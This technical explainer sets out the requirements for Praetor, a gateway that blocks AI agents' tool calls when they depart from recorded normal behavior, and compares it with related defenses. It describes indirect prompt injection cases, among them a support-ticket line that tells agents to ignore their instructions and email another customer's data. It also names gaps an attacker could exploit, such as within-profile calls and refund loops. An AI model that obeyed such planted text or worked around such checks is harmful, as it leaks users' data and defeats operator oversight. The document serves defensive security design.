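# Requirements for a gateway that halts AI agents' tool calls when they depart from recorded normal behavior

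## What the gateway does and the five requirements set for it

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it act. The model only produces text, some of which consists of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, made of a tool name and parameter values, to read a file, query a database or send an email, for example. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the task ends. A session's trace is the ordered list of its tool calls, with their parameter values.

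Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Developers expose data through servers, and AI applications connect to those servers as clients (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). A sample call in the protocol's July 2026 release notes contains little more than a tool name, "search", and one argument, the query "otters".

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and allows or halts each call before it runs. For the gateways covered here, the operator first collects traces of the agent's ordinary work that are believed to be free of attacks (the benign corpus). A program compiles these traces into a behavioral profile of which calls may follow which, and with what parameter values. The gateway then halts any call that does not fit the profile. Dang (2026) set five requirements for such a gateway in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*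 and built one, Praetor. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a similar system that blocks calls outside known legitimate executions and also records where each parameter value came from.

### How text in a ticket becomes an action

These gateways mainly address indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one body of text, with no reliable boundary between commands and data. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker without direct access to the application can exploit this by planting instructions in a web page, code repository or email that the model is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated such attacks on systems including Bing's GPT-4 chat, and foresaw assistants that would follow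 instructions in an email to look up personal data and send it out.

Newer models resist these attacks better, but not fully. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is a concern for a service that anyone can write to. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 malicious tickets would succeed is about 63%. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised the two most resistant models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks,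 and the least resistant, an open-weight model, 94.3% of the time. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and operators who host an open model themselves have the most to gain from a control outside the model.

Criminals already use the technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed in October 2026. The emails contained a lure for the human recipient and hidden text for the assistant that summarizes the inbox.

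Dang illustrates the problem with a customer-service agent that has three tools: `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`. The agent normally calls them in that order. Suppose a ticket contains a customer's account details and a forwarded message in which an outsider tells any AI system to email those details to the outsider's address. The agent calls `read_ticket`, which adds the outsider's instruction to the model's input along with the rest of the ticket. The agent's next call is `send_email`, with the outsider as recipient.

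Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, got much the same result on commercial software. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, he added a line to a support ticket in ServiceNow, a platform for business workflows, asking any AI agent to ignore its instructions and email data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read the ticket enlisted other agents with access to customer records and email, and together they carried out the request. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed, but warned customers of the risk. Costello thought that only a human in the loop would fix the problem, and that customers would then lose the automation they had bought. The Model Context Protocol's documentation also recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. A gateway makes some of those denials automatically, which is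 useful mainly when there are too many calls for a person to read.

### Why the order of calls matters

A simpler filter examines each call by itself. The firewall in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) extracts the text from a call's parameters, compares it with 22 patterns for threats such as database attacks and access to password files, and then applies written policies. It blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's own test suite and mistakenly flagged 6 of 500 benign calls. Filters like this work well when the harm is visible in the call, as in a database query that also deletes a table.

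The `send_email` call in the example has no such mark. The agent uses that tool every day, the address is valid and the body is ordinary prose. One of the Aegis patterns covers personal data, including email addresses, but a legitimate reply to a customer contains an email address too, so halting every match would halt the agent's normal work. An operator could instead restrict the recipients, which works well when the list is short and fixed, but in customer service it usually isn't. Even the natural rule for this agent, that a reply goes only to the person who filed the ticket, depends on an earlier call.

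A gateway that tracks earlier calls can check the order of calls. In the recorded traces, `send_email` comes after `write_summary` and never directly after `read_ticket`. The profile therefore has no entry for the step the attacker needs, and the gateway halts the call whatever its parameters contain.

Dang tested this difference with 200 attacks that opened with three benign calls and ended in a malicious one. In three structured workflows (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration), Aegis let 75% of them run and Praetor let none run. Dang designed these attacks to exploit the blind spot of per-call filters, so the 75% is good evidence that the weakness exists but not of how often real attackers would find it. Attackers can also adapt by planting an instruction to write a summary first. The order of calls would then look normal, and only a check on the recipient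 or the text could still halt the email.

To track the order of calls, the gateway must also know which calls belong to the same session. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so each request is now independent of the others. A gateway for that version has to obtain or create its own session identifier, or it cannot tell one agent's `read_ticket` call from another's.

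The gateway's underlying idea dates from 1996, when *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, by Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, profiled Unix programs by the short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file) that they made in normal use. The method slid a small window along a trace to record which calls followed which, then counted the combinations in a new trace that were missing from the record. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the record. Four known attacks on sendmail and a printing program produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%. The researchers ignored parameter values, analyzed the traces afterwards and blocked nothing. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, by Somayaji and Forrest, later described a system that delayed or aborted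 unusual system calls as they happened. Forrest and colleagues expected regular sequences because a program's code is mostly static and its system calls occur at fixed places in that code. A language model has no such fixed path, so an agent's calls can be regular only if its job is narrow. Dang therefore recommends the method for agents with a stable set of call sequences and not for general-purpose assistants.

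### What the attacker can and cannot do

Dang assumes that an attacker can write to data the agent reads and may thereby induce the agent to issue any tool call. The attacker does not control the gateway, the benign corpus or the machine. Yuan and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions. They trust the enforcement software but not the model, whether a harmful call results from an injection, a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards) or faulty reasoning. The decision to halt an unusual call does not depend on its cause.

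Dang considers two attackers who differ in how much they know about the profile. One knows only the names of the tools. The other holds some of the recorded traces and tries to reconstruct the profile from them. Builders would do well to plan for the second, because traces are log files, which get copied to support vendors, test systems and former employees' laptops.

Three dangers are outside Dang's threat model, and anyone who accepts such a gateway must handle them by other means. Poisoned training traces are probably the most serious. If an attacker's calls get into the benign corpus, the profile will permit them from then on, so Dang advises recording the corpus in an isolated staging environment, with prompts the operator has prepared, and not in live use. Dang also excludes calls that bypass the gateway, as do Yuan and colleagues. For instance, an agent with permission to run scripts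 might reach a mail server from inside a script without issuing `send_email`. Denial of service is also out of scope. An outsider could hold up the customer-service desk without stealing anything, either by flooding the gateway with requests or by filling tickets with text that provokes forbidden calls.

### The five requirements

Soundness means that no call outside the profile ever runs. In the example, if the profile lacks the step from `read_ticket` directly to `send_email`, a sound gateway halts that `send_email` call every time. If the profile contains the step, soundness gives no protection against it. Soundness requires the gateway to enforce the profile, so an attack that does harm using only permitted calls (a within-profile attack) does not violate it.

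Efficiency matters because every call waits for the gateway's decision. The delay must be small and stay small as the agent acquires more tools and the profile grows. This counts against using a second language model to read each call in context and judge whether it makes sense, an otherwise attractive design. Yuan and colleagues put typical model response times in interactive agents at roughly 1 to 30 seconds, and an agent that makes twenty calls would face that delay twenty times. Praetor does the computationally intensive analysis in advance, when it compiles the profile, so each call needs only a table lookup and a check of its parameter values.

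The log of halted calls must be tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can tell if anyone has deleted or altered an entry. This is a weaker requirement than preventing changes, since someone with enough access to the machine can still destroy records, but not without leaving signs. Tamper-evidence is useful after an incident, when an investigator needs to know whether the outsider's ticket was the first attempt or one of many.

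The gateway must also work with an existing agent without requiring operators to retrain the model or rewrite the agent's code. Many operators buy both from suppliers and cannot change either. The requirement also matters for security, because a control that relied on the model's cooperation would fail when injected text had redirected the model. Praetor accepts tool calls in formats that agents already use. When it halts a call, it returns an error in the same format, so the agent can handle the refusal like any other failed call.

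Evolvability is the capacity to revise the profile when the agent's legitimate work changes. If the company adds a fourth tool for issuing refunds, the old profile has no entry for it, so the gateway halts every refund. But revision must not let attackers get their own calls permitted. A gateway that added every call it observed to its profile would eventually permit an attack that was repeated often enough. Dang therefore lets new behavior into the profile only after a person has approved it. Forrest and colleagues had acknowledged that they made no provision for normal behavior to change over time.

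### Measuring attacks and lost work

Tests of a gateway need two figures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that result in the intended malicious action. If 1,000 planted tickets lead to 22 emails to outsiders, the ASR is 2.2%. A ticket that misleads the model does not count as a success if the gateway halts the resulting call. The benign task failure rate (BTFR) is the share of legitimate tasks that fail because the gateway blocked a call they needed. A false block, meaning a halted legitimate call, does not count toward the BTFR if the agent completes the task another way.

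A gateway can reach an ASR of 0% by halting every call or a BTFR of 0% by allowing every call, so the two figures are informative only together, for the same gateway at the same settings. In the three structured workflows, Dang measured an ASR of 79.0% with no gateway and 2.2% with Praetor. At its default settings, Praetor caused 2 of 100 benign test tasks to fail, a BTFR of 2.0%.

Attack figures from different tests are rarely comparable. Dang's 79.0% comes from a fixed set of benchmark attacks. The competition's 0.5% to 8.5% comes from people who wrote their own attacks against particular models, and the tracker's percentages come from series of up to 15 attacks. A buyer comparing two products should first find out what each supplier counted as one attempt and whether the attacks were written with that kind of gateway in mind.

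## Build the behavioral profile from recorded traces

The profiler, a program of about 250 lines, compiles Praetor's profile from a log. Each line of the log records one tool call, with the tool name, parameter values, session identifier and timestamp. The profiler sorts the lines into traces, turns the traces into a graph of permitted steps, deletes the parts of the graph that rest on too few examples, and attaches tests of parameter values to the remaining steps. The operator can set four numbers: the context width w (3 by default), the minimum count for keeping a part of the graph (also 3), and two slack factors (0.05 each) that loosen the tests on numbers and on text.

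### States and transitions

A profile that listed only the agent's tools would ignore their order, while a profile that stored whole traces would halt any session that differed from all of them. Dang stores short stretches of history instead. Each state of the profile is a tool name together with up to w tool names before it. If t[j] is the tool name at position j in a trace, then

`state(j) = (t[j], (t[j−w], …, t[j−1]))`

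Near the beginning of a trace, fewer than w earlier names exist, so the state holds all of them. A separate start state represents a session that has made no calls yet. The profiler records a transition from the start state to the first call's state, then from each call's state to the next. With each transition, it stores the parameter values of the call that the transition leads to.

Ten traces of the customer-service agent are enough to see the method work. In six of them the agent calls `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`. In three more it reads a second, linked ticket before it writes the summary. In the tenth it reads one ticket, writes the summary twice and sends the email. With w = 3, the profiler gets eight states besides the start:

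| State | Tool | Tools before it | Visits | Recorded transitions out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `read_ticket` | none | 10 | 7 to B, 3 to D |
| B | `write_summary` | read | 7 | 6 to C, 1 to G |
| C | `send_email` | read, write | 6 | none |
| D | `read_ticket` | read | 3 | 3 to E |
| E | `write_summary` | read, read | 3 | 3 to F |
| F | `send_email` | read, read, write | 3 | none |
| G | `write_summary` | read, write | 1 | 1 to H |
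| H | `send_email` | read, write, write | 1 | none |

The start state has ten transitions, all to A. `write_summary` has three states because the agent reaches it by three different routes. The current state and the next tool name determine the next state, so a state never has two transitions for the same tool. This makes the graph a deterministic finite automaton.

How much history to keep in each state is a long-standing design choice. The 1996 method of Forrest and colleagues stored pairs of system calls, such as "`read` may follow `open` two places later", so a new sequence could pass by combining pairs from different recordings. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter reported in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* that unbroken runs of a fixed length had since separated normal from abnormal behavior better, and Praetor uses such runs as its states.

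At the other extreme, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, kept only the latest activity, which corresponds to w = 0. Their profiles for twelve public datasets had 7 to 43 states. The same approach would reduce the ten traces above to three states plus the start. But because three of those traces contain two reads in a row, the profile would accept any number of consecutive reads. On the datasets they tested, such profiles rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose calls had been shuffled, but only 61% to 98% of traces with a single call deleted. An attack that skips `write_summary` is also a deletion, which is a good reason to store more history.

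Even at w = 3, a state holds only four tool names. No trace in the example is longer than that, so the profile accepts only the recorded call orders. With longer traces, it can also accept orders that were never recorded. For example, one recorded session might open with `verify_customer`, make four routine calls and issue a refund, while another makes the same four calls without verification and then stops. After the fourth routine call, both sessions are in the same state, so the profile permits the refund in both. Anyone who relies on such an early check should enforce it with a separate written rule.

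### Pruning rare states

Dang removes rarely visited states because tests of parameter values are unreliable when they are based on one or two examples. The published rule deletes every state with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions, along with all transitions into and out of it. Since each deletion can push other states below three, the profiler repeats the step until nothing changes. It never deletes the start state. Finally, it removes any state that a session can no longer reach from the start.

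The rule is wrong as printed. The last call of a trace has no successor, so a state where traces always end has no outgoing transitions, however often the agent visits it. On the ten traces, the first round deletes C, F, G and H, including the ordinary `send_email` state, which has six visits. B and E then have no successors, so the second round deletes them. The third round deletes D and the fourth deletes A. Only the start state remains, with no outgoing transitions, so a gateway using this profile would halt the first call of every session.

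The same thing happens with any corpus whose graph has no loops, because such a graph always contains a state without successors. Loops are also rarer than one might expect, because a state includes its history. An agent that keeps calling one tool returns to an earlier state only at the fifth call in a row. If a loop survives, the rule keeps it and the well-used steps that lead into it, but deletes the steps from the loop to the end of the session. A research agent could then keep searching but could not file its report.

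Dang's own software probably doesn't follow the printed rule. The paper reports a profile with hundreds of states and describes terminal states, from which no further call is permitted, but the printed rule would have removed every terminal state. The algorithm listing contains the same error, so it matters to anyone who rebuilds the profiler from the paper.

A simple fix is to count visits to each state instead of outgoing transitions, in a single pass, and keep a state if at least three recorded calls led to it. On the ten traces, this deletes G and H and keeps A to F, with six transitions. The final reachability pass is still necessary because a state's three visits may have come from three different states that were each too rare to keep.

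Cho and colleagues use a milder filter that never deletes a state. It drops a transition that occurs exactly once in the corpus, unless that transition is the only one out of its state. In this example, it would drop the transition from B to G, and a reachability pass would then remove G and H, giving the same profile. Filtering by transition also helps when two well-visited states are joined by a transition that occurs only once, because the tests attached to that transition would be based on a single example. Builders should consider applying the minimum count to transitions as well as states, which would remove such transitions but cause more false blocks.

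In the example, pruning causes one false block: the gateway will halt the second `write_summary`, even though the agent had a legitimate reason to rewrite its summary. A buyer can check how a supplier prunes by compiling ten traces like these and listing the states that remain. If the profile is empty, the supplier has copied the rule as printed.

### Guards on parameter values

Each remaining transition gets parameter guards, one for each parameter of the call. For numbers, the profiler takes the smallest and largest recorded values and widens the range by 5% at each end:

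`[min − 0.05 × |min|, max + 0.05 × |max|]`

If `read_ticket` has a parameter for the number of messages to load, and the ten sessions opened with values from 5 to 20, the guard on the transition from the start to A accepts anything from 4.75 to 21. Such a range works for quantities but not for identifiers that count upward. If the recorded ticket numbers ran from 41,000 to 41,900, the upper limit would be 43,995, and the gateway would halt every session about a ticket with a higher number. A builder should exempt such parameters or check only their format.

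For parameters with a few fixed values, the guard lists exactly the values that appear in the corpus. Suppose `send_email` takes the name of a reply template. The six sessions that went from B to C used `delivery_delay`, `refund_approved` and `password_reset`, while the three that went from E to F used only the first two. Each transition has its own guard, so the gateway permits a password-reset email after one ticket (B to C) but halts it after two (E to F). Each guard has fewer examples when more transitions lead to the same tool.

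Free text needs a looser test because an agent rarely writes the same summary twice. Praetor uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Praetor's model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per text. If each list is pictured as an arrow from a common origin, texts that mean nearly the same have a small angle between their arrows. The cosine distance D between two arrows is 1 minus the cosine of that angle. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

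From the embeddings e[1] to e[m] of the recorded texts, the profiler computes their average c (the centroid) and a radius r:

`c = (e[1] + … + e[m]) / m`

`r = max D(e[i], c) + 0.05`

The gateway accepts a new text if its distance from the centroid c is at most the radius r. An example with two numbers per text instead of 384 can be worked by hand. Suppose seven summaries accompany the transition from A to B, and their arrows spread evenly over 40 degrees. The centroid points down the middle, so the farthest summary is 20 degrees away, at a distance of 0.060. This gives a radius of 0.110, so the gateway accepts any text within about 27 degrees of the centroid. It rejects a text 60 degrees away, which is at a distance of 0.5.

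The largest distance comes from a single example, so one odd summary in the corpus loosens the guard for every later session. The slack also allows more than it seems to. Even if all the recorded texts were identical, the radius would be 0.05, which admits anything within 18 degrees of them.

There is good evidence that embeddings of this kind can help expose attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, applied the same model to the parameter values and results of tool calls, and trained classifiers to separate attacked sessions from normal ones. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. On test sessions with tasks absent from training, classifiers that saw only tool names and other metadata reached an AUROC of about 0.64. With embeddings of the text,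 they reached 0.89.

However, those attacks mostly altered values and results, so the order of calls was unlikely to reveal them. Zavrak's classifiers also learned from labeled attacks and classified whole sessions, whereas Praetor has only benign examples and draws one boundary around them. The result therefore supports using embeddings more than it supports using a single radius. Zavrak also cut each text to 512 characters before embedding it. A gateway that did the same would not check the rest of a long email, so builders should find out where their own software truncates text.

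A text close in meaning to the recorded ones can still do harm, so Dang switches to exact lists for parameters whose names match a sensitive pattern, such as ending in `_path`. Neither approach works for email recipients, since new customers are on no list and the similarity of two addresses is little evidence of who owns them. *Agent-Sentry* approves a sensitive value automatically only if it is on a list and came from a trusted source, and passes other cases to a language model that compares the call with the user's request. If the operator controls the email tool, a simpler remedy is to have the tool accept a ticket number and look up the customer's address itself, so that the agent doesn't have to supply it.

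The gateway tests each parameter separately, so it accepts any combination of individually acceptable values. It would allow the largest recorded refund with the least trusted recorded payment method, even if the two had never appeared together in a benign session.

The embedding model is part of the profile, because the stored centroids are meaningless under any other model. If the operator changes the model, the profiler must process the corpus again. Praetor's gateway runs a compressed version of the model to save time, while Dang describes the profiler as using the ordinary version. Builders would do well to use the compressed version in both places, since the two versions can give slightly different embeddings for the same text.

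### Two sessions run through the profile

A new ticket comes in about a refund. The agent calls `read_ticket` and requests 12 messages. The start state has a transition for this tool and 12 is in range, so the gateway allows the call and moves the session to A. The agent then calls `write_summary` with a text 15 degrees from the centroid. That is a distance of 0.034, within the radius of 0.110, so the session moves to B. The agent then calls `send_email` with the template `refund_approved`, which is on the list, and the session ends in C.

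In the injected session, the same first call leads to A, but the ticket contains the outsider's instruction and the agent next calls `send_email`. The profile's only transitions from A are for `read_ticket` and `write_summary`, so the gateway halts the call without testing its parameters. The session stays in A, and the agent may still write its summary and finish the legitimate task.

Session boundaries affect both cases. C has no outgoing transitions, so if an agent went on to a second ticket in the same session, the gateway would halt its next `read_ticket` call. A live session must begin and end where the recorded sessions did. An operator whose agent works through a queue of tickets has to either start a new session for each ticket or record whole queues.

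### The size of a real profile and of its corpus

For a customer-service agent with 15 tools, Dang compiled 500 benign traces into a profile in 12 seconds. The profile had 450 states and 620 transitions and took up 85 KB. With w = 3, 15 tools allow up to 15⁴, or 50,625, states, but the agent's behavior was regular enough that more than 99% of them went unused. Only about a tenth of the transitions carry embeddings, which take up roughly 1.5 KB each and make up most of the file. To test for false blocks, Dang trained on 400 of the traces and held out the other 100.

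Agents with more varied work have larger profiles. With 500 training traces each, the profile for a travel planner with 32 tools had 840 states and 1,210 transitions, and the profile for a research agent with 64 tools had 1,120 states and 1,650 transitions.

Dang reports an average of 1.8 outgoing transitions per state for the customer-service profile, but 620 transitions across 450 states give an average of 1.4. The two figures would agree if about 106 states had no outgoing transitions and the reported average covered only the rest. That is a guess, but if it is right, the software keeps the final states that the printed rule deletes.

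It is hard for an operator to know when to stop recording. Warrender and colleagues plotted the number of distinct sequences against the total number recorded. Nearly every sequence was new at first, then the curve flattened, and they stopped adding training data once its slope fell below a preset value. The curves had long flat stretches followed by several new sequences close together, so they read the same traces from different starting points and averaged the results. An operator who stops at the first flat stretch may stop too early.

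Cho and colleagues give a formula for the number of traces. Suppose there are k different transitions, and each occurs in at least a share p of sessions. To record all of them at least once with probability 1 − q, it is enough to have

`N ≥ (1/p) × ln(k/q)`

traces, provided that sessions are independent of one another. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 1% and q = 5%, this gives 693 traces. The same values with Praetor's 620 transitions give 943. A minimum count of three raises the requirement further, and behavior that occurs in fewer than 1% of sessions needs more traces still. Dang regards 500 traces as a sparse minimum and recommends about ten times as many before the gateway starts to block calls.

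Coverage depends on the variety of the recorded traces as well as their number. To profile the mail program sendmail, Forrest and colleagues first listed everything that might change its behavior, such as message length, forwarding and bounced mail. They wrote test messages for each item and kept adding messages and recording the mismatches. Many of the variations made little difference, but forwarded and bounced mail changed the traces. For the ticket agent, a comparable list would include empty tickets, attachments, failed searches and customers who write in another language.

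Prepared inputs like these suit the isolated environment that Dang recommends to keep attackers' calls out of the corpus. But Warrender and colleagues, who used months of live recordings for some programs, cautioned that results on synthetic traces do not necessarily predict performance in the field. A sensible compromise is to build the profile from prepared sessions, then run the gateway on live traffic without blocking and have a person review the calls it would have halted.

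### Allowing calls in a different order

Praetor has no way to represent two calls whose order doesn't matter. If an agent looks up a customer's orders, payments and address before it replies, it can make those calls in six different orders. The profile permits only the orders that appear in the corpus, and with a minimum count of three, the operator needs at least 18 traces to cover all six.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assigning each tool to a level. Its main example is a clinic agent that extracts a patient's symptoms, asks which departments to visit, and fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order.

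The method first sets a tool's level to its earliest position in any trace. It then lowers levels until they are consistent across all traces, and tools that appear in both orders end up on the same level. Next it splits each trace into short units with one tool per level, such as (symptoms, recommendation, orthopedics) and (symptoms, recommendation, psychiatry). A new session passes this part of the check if all its units appear in the recorded traces. With 18 departments, 18 units replace 306 ordered pairs of departments.

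This flexibility weakens security. If the ticket agent once emailed a customer an acknowledgment before it wrote the summary, `write_summary` and `send_email` would share a level, and reading a ticket followed directly by sending an email would become a normal unit. A single trace is enough because the published algorithm has no minimum count for levels. Praetor with the repaired pruning rule would need three traces.

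TraceAegis also checks whether the calls in a session make sense together. A language model extracts the conditions for each unit's final action, and TraceAegis then merges similar units into a general rule, such as sending patients with knee or arm pain to orthopedics. For a new session, a model checks whether the conditions hold. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the calls are in a normal order but break the rule.

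Praetor has no equivalent, because its guards compare a value only with earlier values on the same transition, not with the ticket that the agent has just read. Liu and colleagues use quite lenient rules, though. They tell the model to accept a set of conditions if one item in it matches, and to let an empty value match anything.

The results are good, but they need some explanation. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are truly abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal sessions that the system flags. F1 combines them as

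`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

and is high only if both are high. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis scored 0.965 in the clinic scenario and 0.932 in a corporate purchasing scenario. (The introduction to the paper gives 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for purchasing, the reverse of its results table.) DeepSeek-V3 by itself scored 0.850 and 0.842. Most of the gain came from the levels: in the clinic scenario F1 fell to 0.756 without them, and to 0.908 without the rules of meaning.

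F1 also depends on how common abnormal sessions are. The clinic figures match a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions, in which TraceAegis caught 289 abnormal sessions and raised 10 false alarms, or one for every 30 normal sessions. At that rate, if only one session in 1,000 were an attack, an analyst would have to read about 33 false alarms for each attack.

TraceAegis examines sessions only after they end and flags suspicious ones for investigation. It could not have stopped the outsider's email, so it is better suited to reviewing logs than to replacing the gateway. Its levels are still useful on their own because computing them doesn't require a language model. A builder could compute them on the benign corpus, list the orders missing from the profile, and have a person decide which ones Praetor should permit.

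## Halt calls outside the profile, and test what it still lets through

Praetor's gateway keeps a pointer to each session's current state in the profile. It executes call k, with tool t[k] and parameters p[k], only if

`next(s[k−1], t[k]) exists and guard(s[k−1], t[k], p[k]) = true`

where s[k−1] is the state that the last allowed call led to.

Every session begins in the start state, and each executed call follows a transition and passes its guards, so the executed calls can never form a trace outside the permitted set. This makes the gateway sound relative to the profile, but it doesn't guarantee that permitted calls are harmless. Dang deliberately made the permitted set wider than the recorded sessions to reduce false blocks, and even a recorded call can do damage when the agent makes it to serve an attacker's goal.

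### Test every refusal

The argument from construction applies to the design, but the program that implements it can still have bugs. Profiles are small enough to test exhaustively. The customer-service profile has 450 states and 15 tools, which makes 6,750 combinations, and 620 of them have a transition. A test program can put a session in each state, call each tool, and confirm that the gateway halts the 6,130 calls that have no transition. The test should run again whenever the profiler compiles a new profile.

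Mistakes are more likely in the guards. Dang does not specify what happens when a call contains a parameter that never appeared in the benign corpus. For example, if none of the recorded `send_email` calls used the optional `bcc` field, the profile has no guard for it, and a gateway that tests only guarded parameters would send a blind copy to anyone. The gateway must halt that call, as well as calls with missing or malformed values, calls with an unknown session identifier, and calls that arrive while the embedding model is down. Testers should cause each of these failures on purpose, since programmers often let a request through when a check fails to run.

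### Only some rules are enforceable

Operators usually want more than for calls to match recorded behavior. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which rules a gateway can enforce if it must decide on each call before an irreversible action. In this theory, a policy is a set of acceptable traces. A gate is sound for a policy if the calls it executes never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it executes every call unchanged whenever the proposed calls comply.

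Ray proved that a gate can be both sound and transparent only for a safety property. A policy is a safety property if every violation occurs when a specific call completes a sequence that no later call can repair. For example, "Send nothing after the user revokes access" is a safety property because the first email sent after the revocation permanently violates it.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. The confirmation may still come after any unconfirmed payment, so the agent has never definitely broken the rule. A gate that allows the payment is unsound if the agent never confirms it, but a gate that halts the payment is not transparent, because the agent might have confirmed it next. Software that could hold the payment back until it was confirmed could enforce the rule, but a gateway that must answer each call as it comes cannot. The general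 proof uses the same dilemma. If a policy is not a safety property, some endless trace violates it even though every beginning of that trace could still continue in a way that satisfies the policy. A transparent gate must therefore allow each call in the trace, and so it allows the whole violation.

Builders can often restate such a rule as a safety property, such as "no payment without a prior confirmation" or "no second payment while the first is unconfirmed". Adding a deadline doesn't help much, since the gateway could detect that a confirmation was late but could not make the agent send it. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, acknowledge the same limit in a gateway they built at Google, noting that if an injection causes the agent to stop working, there is no unauthorized call to halt. Even a gateway that stops the ticket agent from emailing an outsider cannot ensure that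 the customer gets an answer.

Praetor's permitted set is a safety property, because after the first call without a matching transition, no later call can bring the trace back into the set. Praetor is therefore both sound and transparent for its own profile, by Ray's definitions. Its security failures and false blocks both come from differences between the profile and what the operator wants, so attack tests of a correctly built gateway test the profile.

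### Rules that need a longer memory

The second condition of Ray's theorem is that the gate must be able to determine from what it stores whether the calls so far comply. With the default context width of 3, Praetor stores four tool names, which is too little for two rules that many operators would want.

The profile doesn't cap total spending. If the recorded refunds ranged from $5 to $80, the guard accepts any refund from $4.75 to $84, but it doesn't track their sum. If the profile contains a loop that includes a refund, the agent can repeat the loop indefinitely and pay up to $84 each time. New sessions make this worse because each one starts with a fresh pointer, so an outsider who files 50 tickets gets 50 chances at a refund.

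The other is a lasting ban. Suppose a customer withdraws consent to be emailed, and the agent records this with a `revoke_consent` call. After four more calls, the state no longer includes the revocation, just as it can lose an early `verify_customer` call, so the profile may permit an email. Raising w by one delays the problem by only one call.

The remedy for both is a short list of written rules with their own stored data, which the gateway checks alongside the profile. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the distinction with transfers. A cap on a single transfer needs only the parameters of the call, whereas a cap on a team's total spending needs a stored balance that changes over time. Refund histories, duplicate payments, trip budgets and scarce inventory all call for stored data of this kind. For revocation, a single yes-or-no flag is enough. For the spending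 cap, Ray keeps one running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if

`total[recipient, day] + amount ≤ cap`

The gateway must get the day from a trusted clock. A cap per recipient does not limit what the agent pays to many recipients, so a builder should also cap the overall total. The gateway must check and update each total in one step. Otherwise, two sessions could both read a total of $900 against a $1,000 cap and each approve an $80 payment, bringing the total to $1,060.

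Written rules can be faulty too, and a rule that never blocks anything is easy to overlook. Ray proved that software can check whether a rule can ever block anything, provided the rules use only totals that never decrease and compare each total with a fixed number. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test them for zero, no general check exists, because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Caps and quotas rarely need decreasing counters, because a daily limit can start a new total each day.

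### What Praetor's attack tests found

Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a public collection of agent scenarios and attacks. The main results cover three structured scenarios: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. For each defense, Dang ran 1,000 attempts from each of five attack families in every scenario, or 15,000 in total. Multi-step exfiltration is the theft of data through a series of calls. Tool poisoning tampers with the agent's tools, and memory manipulation tampers with its stored memory.

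| Attack success rate (%) | No gateway | Aegis | Praetor | Praetor and Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 86.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Indirect injection | 78.1 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Multi-step exfiltration | 89.5 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 79.0 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Praetor's 2.2% amounts to 330 successful attacks. If the software works as designed, all 330 stayed within the profile, since it would have halted any others. Praetor did worst on indirect injection, the main threat such gateways address. The attack success rate also varied by scenario, from 1.5% in customer service to 3.2% in operating-system automation, and was higher still for more open-ended agents. Adding Aegis, which examines each call by itself, stopped almost two-thirds of the remaining successful attacks.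 This is a good reason to use both, because a per-call filter can catch a harmful value in calls that follow a normal order.

The zero for multi-step exfiltration has two possible causes. Either the profile doesn't contain the tool, or it contains the tool but not at that point in the session. In customer service, 42% of the 1,000 attempts failed because the tool was absent and 58% because the order was wrong. The shares were 28% and 72% in database administration, and 15% and 85% in operating-system automation, where the agent had 45 tools. A plain list of the agent's tools would have stopped the attempts that used absent tools, so only the other attempts show the benefit of tracking the order.

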